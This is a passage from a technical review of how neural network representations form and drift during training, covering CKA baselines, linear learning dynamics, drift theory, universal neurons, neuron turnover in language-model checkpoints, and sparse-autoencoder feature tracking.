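Two networks can have a CKA score of 0.8 without having learned anything. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 language models from different families and compared the models' activations at the last token of each problem. The average CKA was 0.612 between the trained models and 0.864 between the same models with random weights. A second measure, based on shared nearest neighbours, was also higher for the untrained models, at 0.592 compared with 0.435 for the trained ones.

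Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their shared design, and that training makes the models less similar. The size of the effect is less certain because, as they acknowledge, CKA can be inflated when there are few inputs relative to the number of dimensions, and they used 800 inputs, fewer than the number of dimensions in a typical layer of these models. They also compared different models, so 0.864 is not the baseline for two checkpoints of one run.

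Image classifiers show the opposite pattern. In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) compared convolutional networks trained on ImageNet from different random weights, using a measure that allows for rotation. Training raised the average similarity between them by 145% in the lower half of the networks and by 494% in the upper half. Kornblith and colleagues likewise found that trained classifiers were much less similar to untrained ones than to each other. The baseline evidently varies with the type of network, the inputs and the measure, so researchers have to determine it for each study.

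For checkpoints of a single run, one baseline is the similarity between a layer at step 0 and its final state. Suppose a layer scores 0.80 against its final state at 20% of training. If it scored 0.20 at step 0, it has covered three quarters of the distance to 1, but if it scored 0.75, it has covered only a fifth.

Another baseline is the final state of a model trained from different random weights. If that also scores 0.80 against the checkpoint, the score reflects what any such model learns from the data and is not evidence that this run has kept anything specific to it. This seems to apply to the Pythia results in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, where Pythia at 4% of training was about as similar to Mamba as to its own final state.

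Two runs becoming alike early also doesn't show that either has stopped changing, because two models can stay equally similar to each other while both change. Kapoor and colleagues found that nearly all the similarity between their image classifiers appeared within the first epoch. For copies of Pythia-160M, similarity peaked at 8 to 10 billion tokens, about 3% of the run, then stayed level or fell slightly while the models kept getting better at predicting text. Kapoor and colleagues caution that the plateau may reflect the limits of their measures and not an absence of change.

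## Why would a network learn some structure first, and what could move it later?

Nandan and colleagues cite Saxe and colleagues as theoretical support for the claim that lasting patterns form early. Saxe and colleagues' paper does explain why a network learns some things before others. It builds on their earlier paper, *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013). Both study linear networks, whose neurons output weighted sums with no nonlinear step. Such networks are too simple for most real tasks, but their learning equations have exact solutions.

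### Strong patterns first

Suppose a network with one hidden layer learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The canary and the salmon can move, and each item also has a property of its own, such as flying or having petals. A singular value decomposition splits the correlations between items and properties into patterns, each with a strength s. The pattern that distinguishes animals from plants is stronger than the one that distinguishes birds from fish, because it accounts for more of the data.

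In the simplest case, a pattern reaches the output through one weight into the hidden layer, w₁, and one weight out of it, w₂. Their product a = w₁w₂ measures how much of the pattern the network has learned, and a = s means all of it. Gradient descent on the squared error changes the weights according to

τ dw₁/dt = w₂(s − a) and τ dw₂/dt = w₁(s − a).

If the two weights start out equal, this gives τ da/dt = 2a(s − a), whose solution is an S-shaped curve:

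a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀).

Here t is the time in epochs, a₀ is the initial value of a, and τ = 1/(Pλ) for P training examples and learning rate λ. Learning starts slowly because each weight's update is multiplied by the other weight, and both are tiny. It speeds up as they grow, then levels off as a approaches s.

The solution assumes small random starting weights, nearly uncorrelated inputs, and a learning rate low enough for the noise from individual examples to average out. It also assumes that the patterns don't compete for the same hidden neurons, although simulations that started from ordinary small random weights produced nearly the same curves.

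With τ = 1 and a₀ = 0.01, a pattern of strength 4 and a pattern of strength 1 reach these stages at the following times:

| Strength | 10% learned | Half learned | 90% learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 2.30 | 3.40 |

The network almost finishes learning the strong pattern before it makes much progress on the weak one. With 1,000 examples and a learning rate of 0.0001, τ is 10 epochs, so the network takes 7.5 epochs to learn half of the strong pattern and 23 epochs to learn half of the weak one. A network with no hidden layer would learn half of either pattern at t ≈ 0.69, so the order comes from having two layers of weights.

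This explains why networks can learn broad categories before fine distinctions, and why long plateaus can end in sudden improvement. It may also explain why the largest principal components of the ResNet-50 in the previous section developed within an epoch, while smaller ones took much longer. But it doesn't set a point in training by which a network's structure is complete. Learning time is roughly proportional to 1/s, so a network trained on a dataset with many weak patterns keeps learning new ones for a long time.

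Predictions can also reverse during training. After learning the animal–plant pattern, the network predicts more strongly that a salmon can fly, because one of the two animals in its training data can. Learning the bird–fish pattern later corrects this.

In the 2013 paper, a network with a nonlinear function at each neuron followed similar curves on the same task, but according to the paper, this similarity probably depends on the problem.

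### Patterns in the data, not neurons

The S-curve describes what the network has learned but not which neurons carry it. Let W₁ be the weights into the hidden layer and W₂ the weights out of it. The full solution is

W₁ = Q√A Vᵀ and W₂ = U√A Q⁻¹.

The diagonal matrix A holds the learned strength a(t) of each pattern. V and U record which items and properties belong to each pattern. Q can be any invertible matrix and is close to a rotation when the starting weights are small. Q cancels out of the network's overall computation, W₂W₁ = UAVᵀ, so the training data don't determine it.

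Saxe and colleagues trained two networks from different small random weights. Neurons in the two networks responded to different mixtures of items, but the similarities between items were almost identical in the two hidden layers. When the starting weights were large, the similarities differed too.

*It's not a Lottery, it's a Race* (Pinson, 2026) offers a theory of how individual neurons learn in nonlinear networks with one hidden layer that sort inputs into two classes. Early in training, each neuron's incoming weights turn towards a direction useful for the task. Neurons that start near such a direction align sooner, and their weights then grow exponentially faster. As these neurons reduce the error, they also shrink the gradients that slower neurons need to grow.

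On a two-class task made from CIFAR-10, a neuron's starting angle largely predicted how big its weights would become. This supports Frankle and Carbin's conjecture that training selects well-initialized parts of a network, at least in small networks. It is weaker evidence that features stay fixed, because the useful directions can change after the loss first drops. These directions depend at first on simple averages of the data and later on finer statistics, so a neuron whose weights grow large early can still end up responding to something else.

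### Does learning slow to a crawl?

Whether a network develops new features depends partly on its width, starting weights and learning rate. In the lazy regime, which occurs in very wide networks with suitable starting weights and a low learning rate, each weight moves so little that the hidden features stay close to the random ones from initialization. The structure is fixed early only in a trivial sense, because training only changes how the network combines random features. In the feature-learning, or rich, regime, the hidden features change substantially. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) gives exact solutions for linear networks across both regimes.

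The neural tangent kernel helps tell the regimes apart. For two inputs x and x′, it is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

where ∇f(x) lists how much the output on x would change with each weight. A large value means that a training step on x′ also changes the output on x. In the lazy regime, the kernel stays almost constant. *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020) followed it in ordinary deep networks and found that it changes quickly at first and more slowly afterwards.

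This is some evidence for an early formative period, but the kernel doesn't identify individual neurons. Swapping two neurons along with their weights reorders both gradient lists in the same way, so K doesn't change.

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) made a more dramatic claim in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, that training soon takes place in only a few directions. They studied the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves in every direction. In image classifiers with ten classes, the loss curved much more sharply in about ten directions than in the rest, and nearly all of the gradient soon pointed along those ten. After about 100 steps, the subspace that these directions span changed little, though individual directions within it sometimes kept rotating quickly. The next ten directions were not stable in this way.

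Gur-Ari and colleagues suggested that learning might happen mostly inside this small, stable subspace. Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested this in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* When they kept only the part of each update inside the subspace, the training loss stopped falling. When they removed that part and kept the rest, the loss continued to fall, even though the removed part made up most of each update.

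For example, the loss L = ½(100x² + y²) has gradient (10, 1) at the point x = 0.1, y = 1, so 99% of the gradient's squared length lies in the steep x direction. A step with learning rate 0.02 moves x across the valley from 0.1 to −0.1, which leaves the x term of the loss unchanged. The same step moves y from 1 to 0.98, which accounts for all of the decrease in loss. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) derives the general condition, a range of step sizes over which updates overshoot in the steep directions but still make progress in the flatter ones.

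Much of the later learning happens outside the steep subspace, so the early stability of that subspace is poor evidence that the network's internal structure has settled. *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* argues that the steep directions still matter because bouncing back and forth across them pushes the network towards flatter regions.

### How noise can move a finished representation

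Weights can keep moving even when there is nothing left to learn. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, derive this for a linear network that learns to reproduce its input. Its hidden layer computes h = W₁x and its output is W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with Q⁻¹W₁ and W₂ with W₂Q leaves the output the same, because

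(W₂Q)(Q⁻¹W₁) = W₂W₁.

The hidden activations change from h to Q⁻¹h. If Q is a 45-degree rotation of two neurons, this is the change in the earlier example, where French text and quoted speech became mixed.

Their network also has weight decay, which adds γ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. This rules out changes that stretch the activations. For example, with one neuron, the weights 1 and 1 give the same output as 2 and ½, but the squares add up to 2 for the first pair and 4.25 for the second. Rotations don't change the sum of squares, so the lowest-loss solutions form a connected valley floor, and moving along it rotates the representation.

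On this floor, the gradient averaged over all examples is zero, but the gradient for a single example usually isn't. Training on one example at a time therefore keeps disturbing the weights:

1. Noise pushes the weights off the valley floor and the loss pulls them back. If η is the learning rate, their squared distance from the floor averages out at a value proportional to ηγ².
2. Away from the floor, single-example gradients also have a small component along the valley, proportional to γ times the distance. Each step moves the weights along the valley by η times this component.
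3. The loss doesn't oppose movement along the valley, so these steps add up to a random walk. The mean squared step is proportional to η² × γ² × ηγ² = η³γ⁴.

For n uncorrelated inputs with variance 1, the full result is

D = η³γ⁴(n − 1)(n + 2) / (16(1 − γ)),

where D is half the mean squared angle by which the hidden representation of an input turns in one step. Simulations matched the theory closely.

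The formula predicts that doubling the learning rate makes drift eight times faster per step. In this model, drift also disappears without weight decay.

Another prediction is that representations of frequent inputs drift more slowly. In the calculation for large networks, when one input makes up half of the training examples, its representation drifts at about 46% of the rate of the others. This agrees with an experiment in mice, where neural responses to familiar smells drifted more slowly.

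But the predicted drift can be extremely slow. With ten inputs, η = 0.005 and γ = 0.04, values from one of the paper's simulations, a representation takes about 220 billion steps to turn by roughly one radian (57 degrees). Doubling both η and γ reduces this to about 1.7 billion. The model shows that training noise alone can cause drift, but not that the drift would be noticeable in a run of ordinary length.

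It also assumes that the network has reached the valley floor, but a language model usually keeps improving throughout pretraining. In the code model that Wilam studied, the frequency prediction failed, and the data could not be used to test the learning-rate prediction.

### Inputs that the network ignores

Drift can occur without weight decay. In *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, Pashakhanloo (2025) found another source of noise in parts of the input that the network has learned to ignore. An irrelevant part has no effect on the output by itself, but it still produces a weight update when it appears with a relevant part. These updates average out to zero but disturb the representation of the relevant part.

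In a linear network that compresses n inputs into p hidden neurons, the drift rate is approximately

η³v²(p − 1)(n − p)/32,

where v is the variance of each ignored input direction, the relevant directions have variance 1, and v is small. Drift therefore increases with the amount of irrelevant variation. If p equals n, the network has nothing to ignore and drift stops. Simulations with images of handwritten digits confirmed that drift first rises and then falls to zero as the hidden layer grows.

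Pashakhanloo also tested a nonlinear network, where the argument from rotations doesn't strictly apply. The network was trained to output a position on a ring, and each hidden neuron came to respond to a particular stretch of it. Between 1.25 million and 5 million training steps, the stretches that the neurons responded to changed, while the similarities between the network's representations of different positions stayed the same. Drift was again faster with more irrelevant noise.

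### Drift towards flatter solutions

The random walks described so far have no preferred direction, but noise can also push a network towards the flatter parts of a valley, as in the model of Di Carlo and colleagues. Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024), in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, illustrate this with the loss L = (xy)², which is zero everywhere on the x axis. If noise moves y to 0.1 at x = 3, gradient descent pushes the weights in the direction (−0.06, −1.8). If noise moves y to −0.1, the direction is (−0.06, 1.8). The large pushes in y cancel over time, but the small pushes in x both point towards zero, where the valley is flatter. This bias towards flatter solutions is a form of implicit regularization, meaning that training favours certain solutions even though no term in the loss does.

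Ratzon and colleagues then trained a network with one hidden layer to predict what a simulated animal would see next as it moved along a corridor. Its neurons became tuned to positions in the corridor. The loss fell quickly and levelled off, but over a much longer period many neurons fell silent and the rest became more specific. Almost all of their 1,151 simulations, which varied the task, the type of noise and the training algorithm, showed the same fast phase followed by a much slower one. Ordinary gradient descent without noise produced no further change after the loss levelled off.

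They distinguish three overlapping phases of training:

| Main process | Performance | Overall activity statistics | What individual neurons respond to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the task | changes | change | changes |
| Drift towards flatter solutions | stable | change | changes |
| Drift without a direction | stable | stable | changes |

The silencing of neurons is specific to this type of network and noise. Fewer neurons fell silent when the noise was in the training targets instead of the weight updates, although activity still became sparser. In other networks, flatter solutions may look different.

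Drift leaves performance intact only if the weights in later layers keep adjusting to it. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* simulated a network whose hidden weights drifted at random after its output weights were frozen. The network's error on new data rose considerably, while error stayed low in a network that kept training all its weights.

### Both theories in one equation

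In linear networks, the theories of early learning and later drift describe different parts of the same solution, W₁ = Q√A Vᵀ and W₂ = U√A Q⁻¹. The S-curves describe A, which stops changing once the network has learned the patterns. Random drift rotates Q, which the data don't determine. When Q is a rotation, the similarity between inputs in the hidden layer depends only on VAVᵀ, so it can stay fixed while every neuron changes what it responds to.

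What a network learns can therefore settle early, even if the neurons that represent it keep changing.

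## Do individual neurons keep their roles?

Drift theory allows neurons to exchange roles while a network's behaviour stays the same, but only measurements can show how often this happens in real training. Early studies of image classifiers gave mixed evidence. Khan and colleagues labelled the neurons of a ResNet-18 as it learned to classify photographs of places. The neurons' concepts diverged early in training, and most changed little afterwards. But *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training* (2022) describes a neuron in another classifier that responded first to dark backgrounds, then to dark-eyed circles, and finally to heads with a dark eye. Its later roles developed from the earlier ones, but the label "dark background" would have been wrong by the end.

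### Neurons that recur across models

The best evidence that some neurons in language models keep their roles concerns universal neurons, which respond to the same inputs in separately trained models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) searched for them in five GPT-2 models trained from different random weights. They correlated the activations of every neuron in one model with those of every neuron in the other four, over 100 million tokens of text.

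With so many candidates, a neuron's best match may look good by chance. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search using random mixtures of each layer's neurons. For a given neuron, let ρₘ be its highest correlation with any neuron in model m, and ρ̄ₘ its highest correlation with any random mixture. Its excess correlation is

ϱ = the average of (ρₘ − ρ̄ₘ) over the other models.

If a neuron's best matches average 0.75 and its best matches among random mixtures of neurons average 0.20, its excess correlation is 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if this value is above 0.5. Subtracting the random-mixture baseline shows whether individual neurons match, not just whole layers. If two models differed only by a rotation, like the one that mixed French text with quoted speech, random mixtures would match about as well as neurons and the excess would be small.

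By this definition, 4.2% of the neurons in GPT-2 Small are universal, compared with about 1.2% in GPT-2 Medium and 1.3% in Pythia-160M. Many universal neurons respond to something recognizable, such as a particular letter, the token after a comma, or medical text. They are typically inactive on most inputs and strongly active on a few.

These percentages depend on the cutoff, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no principled threshold". They also depend on the baseline. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that GPT-2 Medium's share could be smaller simply because the best random mixture correlates more highly in a larger model.

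### Do universal neurons last?

Nandan and colleagues applied the same definition to five GPT-2 Small models after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps, using 5 million tokens of text. The share of universal neurons grew slightly at every threshold:

| Excess correlation above | 100,000 steps | 200,000 steps | 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.6% | 11.0% | 11.3% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
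| 0.6 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

At the 0.5 threshold, over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint. If neurons gained and lost this status at random, only about 6% would be. Persistence was above 90% in the last two layers and weakest in the middle layers.

This is good evidence that universal neurons tend to stay universal, but it doesn't show that the group formed early, because it includes no checkpoint from the first 25% of training. Also, based on the reported percentages, between 15% and 32% of the neurons that were universal at step 200,000 had not been universal at step 100,000.

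The persistence figure also doesn't show that the neurons kept their roles. At each checkpoint, a neuron counts as universal if it matches any neuron in another model, and the match can change between checkpoints. A neuron that responded to commas at step 100,000 and to medical text at step 200,000 would count as persistent if the other model had a matching neuron each time. Such a complete change may be rare, but the figure can't rule it out. Correlating each neuron's activations with its own activations at the next checkpoint would test this directly.

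Nandan and colleagues also found that setting the outputs of universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, especially in the first layer, while removing non-universal neurons had little effect. They describe the second test as removing all the non-universal neurons, which is hard to believe because the model would then be predicting almost as well with about 5% of its neurons.

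A unit can keep its role within one model even if it doesn't recur in others. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) studied the few channels whose values become far larger than the rest as activations pass from layer to layer. In Pythia-410M, the three largest channels at the end of training had held the top three ranks since about step 4,000 of 143,000. Yet three copies trained with different random seeds had none of their top three channels in common. This role settles on particular channels early, but chance determines which ones. But the role is unusual, and these channels are not neurons in the sense used here.

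### Which neurons matter for a fact?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, followed neurons by their effect on the model's answers. They used 906 facts and associations, such as which city is the capital of a country. A neuron's importance is the change in the log-probability of the right answer when its output is added:

I(v) = log p(answer | x + output of v) − log p(answer | x),

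where x is the activation vector to which the neuron adds its output. At each checkpoint of OLMo-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, they selected the 1% of neurons with the largest effects and compared this set with the one at the next checkpoint.

They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The index peaked at 10.2% around step 70,000 and fell to 4.9% by step 600,000. Because the sets are the same size, this means consecutive sets shared about 19% and then 9% of their members, compared with 1% for two random sets.

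Removing the neurons that were in the top 1% at the time reduced the share of questions where the right answer was among the model's ten most likely tokens by an average of 96%.

The low overlap is harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues didn't report a noise ceiling, the overlap expected if the network hadn't changed. A single neuron often has a tiny effect on a prediction, so the ranking might change even if the network didn't. Splitting the facts in half and comparing the top neurons for each half at the same checkpoint would show how much the ranking varies from noise alone. The gaps between checkpoints also seem to widen from about 10,000 to 100,000 steps, which may explain part of the later decline.

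The overlap was much higher in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer divides its neurons into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few experts. OLMoE's overlap reached 44.2% by the end of training, so consecutive sets shared about 61% of their neurons. Wang and colleagues conclude that this design leads to a stable core of important neurons early in training. But the two models trained on different mixtures of text, so the design may not be the only cause.

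A more recent study found less stability in OLMoE over longer periods. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked OLMoE's neurons by the size of their contribution on texts from eleven domains, including code, medicine and law. The rankings at neighbouring checkpoints had a median correlation of 0.94, but the average correlation between the first and last of the 34 checkpoints was only 0.34.

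Small changes between checkpoints can therefore add up to a large one. If each of the 33 intervals reduced the correlation independently, though, it would end at about 0.94³³, or 0.13. The observed value is higher, which suggests that some changes reverse or that part of the ranking lasts. This comparison is only a rough guide, because rank correlations don't have to multiply this way.

The degree of specialization hardly changed. At the first checkpoint, after 20 billion tokens, the top neurons for two samples of text from the same domain overlapped by 71%, compared with 21% for different domains. The gap stayed close to 50 percentage points for the rest of pretraining. OLMoE therefore had distinct neurons for code or medicine from the first checkpoint, but the specific neurons kept changing.

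Rankings changed much less after pretraining. The median correlation between rankings before and after fine-tuning on example answers was 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.85 in Instella, another mixture-of-experts model. In later stages, which included training on human preferences, the correlations were above 0.99. A neuron that was important before these later stages will probably still be important afterwards, although its importance doesn't determine what it responds to.

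### How to follow 169 elements of Python

Wilam's study of OpenCoder-1.5B improves on the others by measuring a noise ceiling and including some checkpoints only 1,000 steps apart. Its 35 checkpoints span 4.19 billion to 2.03 trillion tokens, all at the same learning rate.

A companion paper describes the measurement. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, generates two sets of prompts for each element of Python, such as the `for` loop. One contains the element in its grammatical role. The other contains the same word in some other role, for example inside a comment or a string. The neurons that respond to the loop are then found as follows:

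1. Record every neuron's activation x at the element's first token.
2. Convert it to z = (x − μ₀)/σ₀, where μ₀ and σ₀ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation at similar positions in ordinary code.
3. Subtract the neuron's average z on the second set of prompts from its average on the first.
4. Select the 5% of neurons with the highest scores, which is 7,373 of the model's 147,456.

A neuron that averages z = 2.5 on loops and 0.5 on the word "for" in comments scores 2. The selected neurons are the element's carrier set.

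To estimate the noise, Wilam repeated the procedure on a second batch of prompts. At a trained checkpoint, the two carrier sets typically shared 84% of their neurons, compared with 28% in an untrained network and 5% for random sets. The noise ceiling is therefore 84%, so a turnover of 16% could come from the prompts alone. Both batches used the same eight basic code structures for each element, so the comparison may underestimate the noise. Resampling the structures lowered the average agreement to 74% at the first checkpoint.

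The choice of neurons also depends on what counts as a similar position. Broader definitions produced carrier sets that shared only 73% to 87% of their neurons with the original ones. Wilam reports turnover for only one of these definitions, but it differed from the original figure by less than 0.01, so the change over training doesn't depend on the exact neurons selected.

The average neuron belongs to more than eight carrier sets, because there are 169 sets and each contains 5% of the neurons. Membership in a set therefore doesn't mean that a neuron has a dedicated role. A neuron can leave the set for `for` because its response weakened or because other neurons overtook it, and in either case it may still respond to loops.

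### Stable behaviour, changing carriers

For the 16 elements whose grammar largely determines a next token, the loss on those tokens stopped falling within the first 4% of training. Over the remaining 96%, it stayed flat in 20 of 24 measurements and rose in the other four.

The model meanwhile came to depend more on its current carriers. Wilam set their activations to zero and compared the resulting loss with the loss after removing random sets of the same size:

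| Tokens seen | Share of training | Extra loss from removing the current carriers (median, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.19 billion | 0.2% | 0.06 nats (0.02 to 0.14) |
| 84 billion | 4% | 0.25 nats (0.03 to 0.66) |
| 2.03 trillion | 100% | 0.40 nats (0.10 to 0.70) |

A nat is the unit of loss when the loss is computed with natural logarithms. An extra 0.40 nats lowers the typical probability of the correct token by a third, while an extra 0.06 nats lowers it by 6%. The last two intervals overlap heavily, so the increase after the first 4% is less certain than the one before it. The effect also varies between elements. At the end of training, the carriers of only eight of the 16 elements had a larger effect than any of 320 random sets. The largest effect was 5.95 nats, for `try`.

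No element's carrier set settled during pretraining, though turnover slowed. Over gaps of 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the share of neurons that left the set, beyond what noise explains, fell from 40% after the first 84 billion tokens to 30% near the end. Including the 16% attributed to noise, nearly half of a carrier set still changed over such a gap late in training. Larger and smaller sets, including the top 1% of neurons, didn't settle either.

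The scores were more stable than the sets. Over 50,000 to 100,000 steps late in training, about half the members of a typical carrier set left, but the cosine similarity between the full lists of scores at the start and end was still roughly 0.75. Part of the turnover therefore comes from neurons crossing the cutoff for membership, so the turnover overstates how much the scores changed.

The method never reported settling in the unaltered data. To check whether it could have detected settling, Wilam added artificial settling points to the data. The method detected over 99% of abrupt ones at any date from 84 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens, and over 99% of gradual ones up to 500 billion, but no gradual ones at 1 or 1.5 trillion. We can therefore rule out a gradual settling in the first quarter of the run after the early checkpoints, but not one that began later.

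### Are the old carriers still useful?

Wilam also took the carrier sets identified at 84 billion tokens and removed those neurons from the finished model. This raised the loss by a median of 0.14 nats more than removing random sets did. The 95% interval, −0.01 to 0.42, includes both zero and an effect as large as the one for the current carriers, so the result doesn't show whether the old carriers had become useless.

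For 11 of the 14 elements tested, removing the early carriers did less damage than removing the current ones, with a median difference of 0.28 nats. The neurons identified early in training for an element such as a `for` loop or a `try` statement were therefore usually less important to it than the current set.

In 57% of about 18 million departures between neighbouring checkpoints, the neuron later returned to the same set, versus 17% for comparable neurons that were outside the set at the same time. The median absence was 10,000 steps. In over 92% of departures, the neuron's score fell by more than the noise, and these neurons returned at about the same rate, so small fluctuations around the cutoff don't explain the returns.

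Yet the complete sets never came back. For 167 of the 169 elements, the set at every checkpoint most resembled the one at a neighbouring checkpoint, not an older one. Wilam describes the current set as a changing sample from a lasting pool of suitable neurons. A neuron labelled early in training may therefore be likely to regain its role even if it has since lost it.

### What could be causing the turnover?

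Before analysing the data, Wilam wrote down nine predictions, assuming that carrier sets would settle. None did, so five couldn't be tested. The data confirmed two: that behaviour settles while carriers are still changing, and that the response to an element doesn't keep growing once its loss is flat. Of the remaining two, one was half right and one failed.

The failed prediction, from drift theory, was that the carriers of common elements would change more slowly than those of rare ones. A pilot study of 30 elements had found a correlation of 0.54 between an element's frequency and the share of its carriers retained. With 162 elements, the median correlation was −0.07 over the first 84 billion tokens, and there was no relationship at later checkpoints either.

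The theory also predicts slower drift at a lower learning rate. When the learning rate fell in a short extra run, turnover slowed for all 169 elements, but the training data changed at the same time, so either change could be the cause.

Wilam discusses five possible causes:

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training noise moves the weights at random | Much of the weights' movement looks like noise | Turnover slows at a constant learning rate and doesn't depend on frequency |
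| Other learning displaces the carriers | Turnover is slightly higher when other carrier sets grow (correlation 0.09) | Neurons in many sets change least |
| A neuron's role spreads to related elements | None that survives a check of the prompts | Related elements gain no more from departures than others |
| Many sets of neurons can do the same job | Behaviour is stable and departed neurons often return | None in this run |
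| Weight decay keeps moving the weights | Can't be ruled out | The weights grew by over 80%, and decay is probably a small part of each update |

The best explanation is that many sets of neurons can do the same job. This is compatible with random movement, since noise could move the network between equivalent arrangements. In the one layer that Wilam measured, the weights moved like a random walk confined to a limited region. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, they covered 65% of the distance expected from an unconfined walk early in training and 30% late in training.

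The original predictions did not include this explanation, though, and part of the evidence for it is the observation it is meant to explain. It also doesn't explain what confines the weights or why they become more confined over time. Wilam proposes training the same model twice on the same data, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one, to separate the effect of the learning rate from the effect of how much remains to be learned.

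The results come from a single training run, whose first checkpoint is too late to show when the carrier sets formed. The evidence on behaviour and reliance covers only the 16 elements with predictable next tokens.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

The studies differ in what they follow, how they choose neurons and how far apart their checkpoints are:

| Study | What it follows | Neurons selected | Gap between checkpoints | Stability |
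|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nandan and colleagues | Whether a neuron is universal | about 5%, by their match in other models | 100,000 steps | over 80% stay universal |
| Wang and colleagues, OLMo | Importance for facts | top 1% | tens of thousands of steps | at most 19% of the set shared |
| Zhou and colleagues, OLMoE | Size of contribution | all neurons in the experts | 36,000 steps on average | rank correlation 0.94, but 0.34 from first to last |
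| Wilam | Response to one Python element | top 5% | 1,000 to 91,000 steps | just over half the set kept over 20,000–30,000 steps, late in training |

Nandan and colleagues found the most stability in the table, even though their checkpoints were the furthest apart. Longer gaps generally allow more change, so checkpoint spacing can't explain the high persistence of universal neurons.

The criterion for persistence probably explains some of it. In OpenCoder, when a neuron left one carrier set, it belonged to another about 98% of the time. If Wilam had asked whether a neuron still carried any of the 169 elements, instead of the same element as before, the neurons would have looked almost perfectly stable. Being universal is a much stricter requirement than belonging to any one of 169 large sets, but it also doesn't require a neuron to keep the same role.

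Selection could explain the rest. Universal neurons are a small minority with unusually large weights and selective responses, and they may be more stable than other neurons. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) provides some support for this. The small groups of neurons behind subject–verb agreement mostly kept their members as they shrank, though some runs were exceptions.

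The five GPT-2 models could help separate these explanations. Researchers could correlate each neuron with itself at the next checkpoint and compare universal neurons with the rest. If only the universal neurons had high correlations, a small minority of neurons would be keeping their roles while most changed theirs.

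## Do learned features persist across checkpoints?

A layer can keep representing a concept even when the set of neurons that respond to it changes. After the rotation in the two-neuron example, the layer still had a direction for French text, but it ran diagonally between the two neurons' axes instead of along the first one. A researcher who tracked the direction instead of the neuron would see that the feature persisted.

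In a real network, nobody knows these directions in advance. Researchers estimate them from the layer's activations, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites activations

An SAE approximates a layer's activation vector x with a few entries from a large dictionary of features. It first computes how active each feature is:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ).

It then adds up the features' directions dᵢ in proportion to their activations:

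x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Training adjusts the vectors eᵢ and dᵢ and the offsets bᵢ and c to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes feature activations, so most features are zero on any given input. The directions usually have a fixed length of 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. Some SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the largest activations, for example the top 32.

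Suppose a French passage gives the two neurons activations of (3, 0) at an early checkpoint and (2.12, 2.12) at a later one. An SAE for the early checkpoint can represent this as 3 × (1, 0), and an SAE for the later one as 3 × (0.71, 0.71). The feature's activation is 3 both times, so its firing pattern hasn't changed. But its direction has turned 45 degrees, so the cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.71 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

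### Linking features across checkpoints

The features in an SAE's dictionary are in arbitrary order, so feature 512 in one SAE is unrelated to feature 512 in another. Even two SAEs trained on the same activations learn partly different features. To follow a feature through training, researchers have to link the dictionaries from different checkpoints, and they have tried three ways to do this.

The simplest way to track features across checkpoints is to keep updating one sparse autoencoder (SAE) as the model trains. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls this SAE-Track. An SAE is trained on the first checkpoint's activations, then used as the starting point for the next checkpoint's SAE, and so on. Activations change little between neighbouring checkpoints, so each later SAE needs at most a twentieth of the initial training data. Each feature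 keeps its index in the dictionary, so researchers can check whether it still responds to the same text.

Another approach is to train a crosscoder, a single SAE for many checkpoints. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, use one of the form

f(x) = σ(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + … + b) and x̂ₜ = Dₜf(x) + cₜ,

where xₜ is the activation vector for the same token at checkpoint t, and σ sets small values to zero. Each feature has one activation per token, which all checkpoints share, but a separate direction at each checkpoint. The directions can have any length, and the penalty multiplies a feature's activation by this length. Training therefore shrinks the direction towards zero wherever the feature isn't useful, so the length shows when the feature is present. To check this, Ge and colleagues trained probes to detect each feature at each checkpoint. The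 longer the direction, the smaller the probe's error, with an average correlation of −0.87.

The remaining option is to train a separate SAE at each checkpoint and match the features afterwards. Stecher and colleagues correlate the features' activations over 20,000 token positions, find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation, and reject any pair that correlates below 0.5.

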